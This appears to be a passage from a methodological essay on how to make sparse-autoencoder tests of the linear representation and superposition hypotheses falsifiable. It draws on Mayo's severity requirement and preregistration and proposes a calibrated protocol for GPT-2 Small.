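Under this definition, the black/white and mine/yours labels for the Othello network are different features. The second can succeed without rescuing the first.

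The tolerance ε has to be well below the error of the best constant guess. Suppose that a concept holds for 1% of tokens, the loss is the share of wrong answers, and ε is 5%. A probe that ignores the activation and always answers "absent" is wrong 1% of the time, so every layer of every network would count as representing the concept linearly.

The definition is harder to apply to an SAE, which researchers use to find features that nobody has listed. Lee and colleagues let a latent's activation serve as the feature, but this can make the claim trivial. A ReLU latent fires when w · x + c is above zero, so a probe with W = w and b = c predicts its firing without error, even if the SAE's weights are random.

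A long list of features that satisfy the definition does not test the whole hypothesis, because the definition does not limit how many features are active at once or require more features than dimensions. A test of sparsity and superposition needs a number for each, set in advance, and a list of features that the SAE should find.

### When a failure is evidence

*Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) sets a minimal condition for evidence called the severity requirement. Data that agree with a claim do not support it if the method would almost certainly have produced agreement even if the claim were false. Mayo calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) applies the same standard to failures, so a result counts against a hypothesis if the hypothesis would very probably have survived the test had it been true.

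Researchers can therefore learn from an SAE's failure only if they know that it usually succeeds when linear sparse features exist, and from its success only if they know that it usually fails when such features don't exist. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends the second check for interpretability methods in general, and suggests running it on systems whose design is known. But as Lee and colleagues point out, researchers have to assume what activations would look like without linear representations.

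Mayo illustrates a test without severity with the work of Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins at Duke University, who claimed to predict how cancer patients would respond to chemotherapy. According to a whistleblower, they had removed over half the samples and kept those that fitted the model best. When other researchers kept training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance. Potti dismissed this result because the critics had not used his method. He blamed an auxiliary assumption, but his method could hardly have revealed that the model was unreliable.

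Preregistration makes such replies harder because researchers write down their hypothesis, method and decision rule before they see the results. It is still unusual in this field. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. But an unsigned online review, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, rates the falsifiability of SAE features as "unclear" because it found no preregistered criterion for refuting them.

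Preregistration alone does not solve Duhem's problem. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a preregistered test of whether a probe could read the "unchosen state" from a language model's activations. The researchers' 293 pairs of examples were enough data by their own criteria, and they had checked that the model could do the task. The probe scored close to chance, so they recorded the hypothesis as not met, but they could not tell whether the information was inaccessible or the probe was unable to read it. A failure would have been informative only if they had also checked the probe beforehand.

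*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) shows how to handle a test that fails its sanity check. One of its preregistered tests looked for an intermediate value at the last token of a prompt. The sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers declared the test unscorable instead of negative. Their other results justify this caution. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a method based on minimal pairs (prompts that differ in one detail) scored 0.88, while a standard probe scored at most 0.14.

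### What to fix for each auxiliary

The table applies the same approach to SAEs. Every check in the third column uses artificial data, a small network with known features, or the text alone, so researchers can run it before training an SAE on the target model.

| Auxiliary | What to fix | Check without the target model | Excuse removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and site | One layer and site, or a list of them | Find known features at their known layer in a small network | The feature was in another layer |
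| Training text | Source, amount, minimum frequency of each concept | Count how often each concept occurs | The SAE saw too few examples |
| Target features | List, labels, loss, tolerance | Label a sample twice and compare; compute the error of a constant guess | The concept was badly defined |
| Dictionary size | A series of sizes with a maximum | Use the same sizes on data with more features than the largest dictionary has latents | A larger or smaller dictionary would have worked |
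| L0 | A selection rule and a maximum | Apply the rule to data whose true L0 the person choosing does not know | The SAE was too sparse or too dense |
| Activation function and penalty | One type of SAE | Test it on nested and correlated features | Another type would have worked |
| Optimizer | Number of steps, seeds, highest share of dead latents | Compare its loss with that of a run started from the true directions | Training got stuck |
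| Encoder | One pass or several steps | Compare it with FISTA, using the true dictionary | The encoder misread good directions |
| Score | Matching rule and threshold | Score the true dictionary and a random one | The score measures something else |
| Usefulness, for practical tasks | The task and the baseline | Give a probe the true feature strengths | Even a perfect dictionary would have lost |

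The score has to measure the right kind of error. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that resemble them statistically but carry no extra information about the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it clearly beats its copy. The study reports 129 discoveries at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 would be spurious on average. This helps check claims that certain latents are related to a task. But a failed recovery test concerns features that the SAE missed, and knockoffs do not limit how many it misses.

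### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol is one example of a complete commitment. Other researchers could reasonably choose different numbers.

1. *Claim.* The model is GPT-2 Small, and the site is the residual stream at layer 8, which has 768 dimensions. The claim is that the layer represents more than 768 features linearly and that at most 40 of them are active on an average token of web text.

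2. *Feature list.* Write programs that label 300 concepts, such as an open quotation mark, a plural subject or French text. Each must hold for at least 0.1% of tokens. A concept qualifies if a linear probe detects it in new text with an F1 score of at least 0.9 and if adding its direction changes the model's predictions in a way specified beforehand. Draw 150 qualifying concepts at random, 50 for tuning and 100 for the test. If fewer than 150 qualify, stop before the SAE test.

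3. *Dictionary sizes and training.* Use Matryoshka SAEs with 3,072, 12,288 and 49,152 latents, each trained on 500 million tokens. Discard any size at which more than 10% of latents are dead, and stop if fewer than two sizes remain.

4. *L0.* At each size, train one SAE with an L0 of 20, one with 40 and one with 80. Keep the value that recovers the most tuning concepts.

5. *Seeds.* Train five new SAEs at each size with the chosen L0. Together with the nine tuning runs, this makes 24 SAEs.

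6. *Statistic.* An SAE recovers a concept if a group of at most five latents detects it with an F1 score of at least 0.8, where the group detects the concept whenever any of its latents fires. Choose the group on half of the labelled text and score it on the other half. For each dictionary size, count the test concepts that at least four of the five SAEs recover. The result, R, is the highest of these counts.

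7. *Calibration where the hypothesis is true.* Before step 3, generate activations in 768 dimensions from 65,536 features, some of them nested or correlated. Make one version with 20 active features on average and another with 40. Give 150 of the features the frequencies and strengths of the real concepts, and run steps 3 to 6 on them. R must be at least 90 in both versions.

8. *Calibration where the hypothesis is false.* Draw activations from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real ones. Define each concept as lying beyond a certain distance along a random direction. A linear probe can detect these concepts perfectly, but the data contain no sparse features. R must be below 30.

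9. *Verdict.* On GPT-2, the test fails if R is below 60 and passes if R is at least 80. Anything in between is inconclusive.

The recovery rule allows five latents so that nobody can blame a failure on a feature that split into a few parts. With 40 active features, the full compressed-sensing formula from the earlier discussion of artificial data requires about 650 dimensions, so the calibration task should be possible in 768. We don't know whether a current SAE could reach 90, but the improved SAE that matched linear probes on SynthSAEBench suggests that one might. If the SAE falls short, the researchers can keep improving it on artificial data for as long as they like, because they have not yet used the test concepts.

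The gap between 90 and 60 allows for real features that are harder to recover than artificial ones. Suppose the SAEs have only a 75% chance of recovering each real feature. If the 100 concepts are independent, R falls below 60 about once in 3,000 tests. But related concepts will often succeed or fail together. If they behave like 25 independent concepts, the chance of an accidental failure rises to about 3%, which still meets Mayo's condition. Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features lacked such a threshold, since it predicted only "many" matches.

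### Which claim a result counts against

Because the protocol tests linear probes before SAEs, its possible results bear on different parts of the hypothesis.

| Result | Counts against |
|---|---|
| At least 30 of the 300 concepts fail with a linear probe, although a nonlinear probe detects them and an intervention shows that the model uses them | Linearity |
| Enough concepts qualify, both calibrations succeed, and R is below 60 | Sparsity, unless the concepts each combine many features |
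| R is at least 80, but a dictionary of 768 perpendicular directions does equally well | Superposition |
| Either calibration fails | The instrument only |

The first row needs its own control, because interference can also make a linear probe fail. For this control, linear probes should detect nearly all of the 150 matched features in the artificial data. Even one well-established nonlinear concept would refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear. The threshold of 30 applies to the weaker claim that most of the listed concepts are linear.

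Linearity also requires features to combine by addition, which single probes do not test. For two concepts that researchers can switch on and off independently in a sentence, they can compare four average activations:

x(both) − x(first only) − x(second only) + x(neither)

If the two features simply add, the remainder is zero. A large remainder is a reason to doubt the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because the network may have another linear feature for the combination.

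In the second row, the assumption about the list remains open. A concept made of 20 features would pass the linear probe and fail the SAE test even if the layer were sparse. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) builds a dictionary from labelled features for a specific task and uses it as a standard for SAEs. The labelled dictionary approximated and controlled the model's computation very well. If a labelled dictionary with few active directions did the same for GPT-2 and the SAE failed, a lack of sparsity would be a less likely explanation for the failure.

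The third row concerns only superposition. A perpendicular dictionary could succeed on GPT-2 even if the layer's features were linear and sparse. The comparison is informative only if the perpendicular dictionary does much worse on the artificial data, where superposition is certain.

### A fixed bundle is still a bundle

Duhem could object that the protocol specifies the auxiliary assumptions in advance but doesn't make them true, so a failed test still refutes only the hypothesis and the assumptions as a group. Mayo warns that specifying a hypothesis in advance does not rule out bias. A researcher could preregister a dictionary that is far too small, follow the protocol honestly, and get an uninformative failure.

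This is why the protocol requires calibration. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that researchers can test auxiliaries separately from appraising the main hypothesis, and can at least block some attempts to explain away an awkward result. After a successful calibration, someone who objects that the dictionary might have been too small also has to explain why the same sizes worked on 65,536 artificial features.

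Wheeler, in *Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem*, replies that nobody, including Mayo, has a well-developed solution to Duhem's problem. The protocol does not need one. It leaves two main assumptions open, that each listed concept consists of a few features and that the calibration carries over to GPT-2. A dispute about two named assumptions is easier to settle than one about ten. It would also help if a defender of the hypothesis tuned the SAE and a sceptic chose the concepts.

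### Artificial data and real features

The assumption that the calibration carries over is the weaker of the two, because the artificial data may be easier than GPT-2's activations in a way that affects calibration. In a related field, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that its forecasting method failed a preregistered calibration criterion because thresholds fitted to one kind of task did not work on another.

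In the Bayesian calculation, doubt about whether the calibration carries over makes a failed test much weaker evidence against the hypothesis. If the test fails by accident 3% of the time, a failure would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 0.70 to 0.07. If there is only an 80% chance that the calibration carries over, and the test fails 90% of the time when the calibration doesn't, a failure would lower the probability only to 0.35.

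More realistic data can narrow the gap. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on word lists from Wikipedia. Its features are known and their correlations come from real text, so researchers could check whether an SAE recovers those features. But each feature is a single word, and a language model's features are probably more varied.

Researchers could also plant features in GPT-2's own activations. They would choose 100 random directions and add each one to the activations of certain tokens, giving it the frequency and strengths of a listed concept. The altered activations would keep the real layer's density and noise, so if an SAE trained on them recovered 90 planted features but only 50 of the listed concepts, those two factors could not easily explain the difference. Correlations between features could still explain it, because the planted features would not co-occur with real ones in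 the usual way. Planting some features as parents and children would test for absorption, but only among the planted features.

The scores can be checked with a different set of controls. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between randomising parts of an SAE, which checks whether a score depends on what the SAE has learned, and randomising the underlying network, which checks whether it depends on what the network has learned. A score that stays high in both cases would be useless for the protocol, even if it did well on artificial data.

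### Room for exploration

Early commitment could also stop researchers from following up surprises. Many of the most convincing uses of SAEs are exploratory. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) gives the example of asking which concepts predict whether people engage with a news headline. Such a study is how researchers find the concepts, so they can't list them beforehand.

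The protocol restricts only the verdict on the hypothesis. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), exploratory research generates hypotheses and need not be preregistered, but others should confirm its results later. The paper also notes that it is not always clear whether a hypothesis came before the result, for instance when a researcher explains a new result with an idea from an older publication. This problem directly affects SAE research, where "the dictionary was too small" was in the literature before most of the failures that it now explains.

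In interviews for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), one participant dropped an objection after realising that the work was exploratory. Another doubted that outsiders could tell whether researchers had kept to their plan, because the researchers might have trained or tested on different data from what they described. For SAEs, publishing the concept lists and trained dictionaries would address much of this concern.

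Plans can also change without losing their value. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study before anyone knows the results, and authors may deviate from the plan if they identify the changes. Reviewers could then catch a badly chosen L0 before the researchers start 24 training runs. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a preregistered study of automatic scores for descriptions of neurons and latents, discarded one way of sampling text because it put the strongest activations in unnatural positions. It made this change before scoring anything and reported it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations across models, lists every preregistered prediction that failed and labels later analyses as exploratory or post hoc.

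Under these rules, the mine/yours labels for the Othello network would have been a new claim, with the intervention as its test.

### Testing superposition without an autoencoder

Some evidence about superposition does not depend on an SAE. Prieto and colleagues define features as being in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature and some decoder can recover every feature's strength with an R² close to 1. They call the superposition linear if a linear decoder can do this, and nonlinear otherwise.

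These conditions suggest a counting test. If a layer with m dimensions represents more than m features, each along its own direction, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. To run the test, researchers would label more than m concepts and train a probe for each.

A simple limit gives the test a more specific prediction. For n features that are uncorrelated with one another, let R²ᵢ be the share of feature i's variance that the best linear map from the activation predicts. Then

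R²₁ + R²₂ + … + R²ₙ ≤ m

because each of the m independent quantities in the activation can account for at most one feature's worth of variance. With 1,536 uncorrelated features in 768 dimensions, the average R² is at most 0.5. If probes nevertheless detected almost all of these features correctly, by means of a threshold, the superposition would be nonlinear.

The features on the list must not be redundant. An Othello board has 192 combinations of square and state, but only 124 of these labels are independent, so they fit without superposition into the 128 dimensions of an Othello network on which researchers have trained SAEs. Each square is in exactly one of three states, so two labels determine the third. The four central squares are never empty, so they need only one label each, which gives 60 × 2 + 4 = 124. Strong correlations have a similar effect, since "December" and "Christmas"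 would count as one feature if they always occurred together.

The test would be too easy if its concepts were single tokens. GPT-2 first maps each of its roughly 50,000 tokens to a vector of 768 numbers. Even with random vectors of equal length in their place, a flat boundary could separate any one from all the others. The test should therefore use concepts that occur together in many combinations.

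Other shortcuts are also unreliable. In a toy network, the matrix of dot products between feature directions shows every overlap, but *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cautions that this calculation for a single bottleneck does not describe a deep network end to end. Nearly perpendicular concept directions are weak evidence too. Lee and colleagues note that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. In 768 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between two random directions is about 0.04.

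*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points to compressed sensing as a source of bounds on the number of features in superposition. Solving the rule of thumb m = 2k ln(N/k) for the number of features N gives

N = k · e^(m/2k)

In 768 dimensions, this allows about 590,000 features if 40 are active at once, 4,700 if 100 are active and 1,400 if 200 are active. These figures are only a guide to what L1 minimisation can recover when the directions are known, but they show how strongly superposition depends on sparsity.

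A narrow model is the most practical choice for a counting test. The test would need at least 769 independent concepts on GPT-2 Small but 513 on Pythia-70M. Both numbers exceed the 300 candidates in the protocol.
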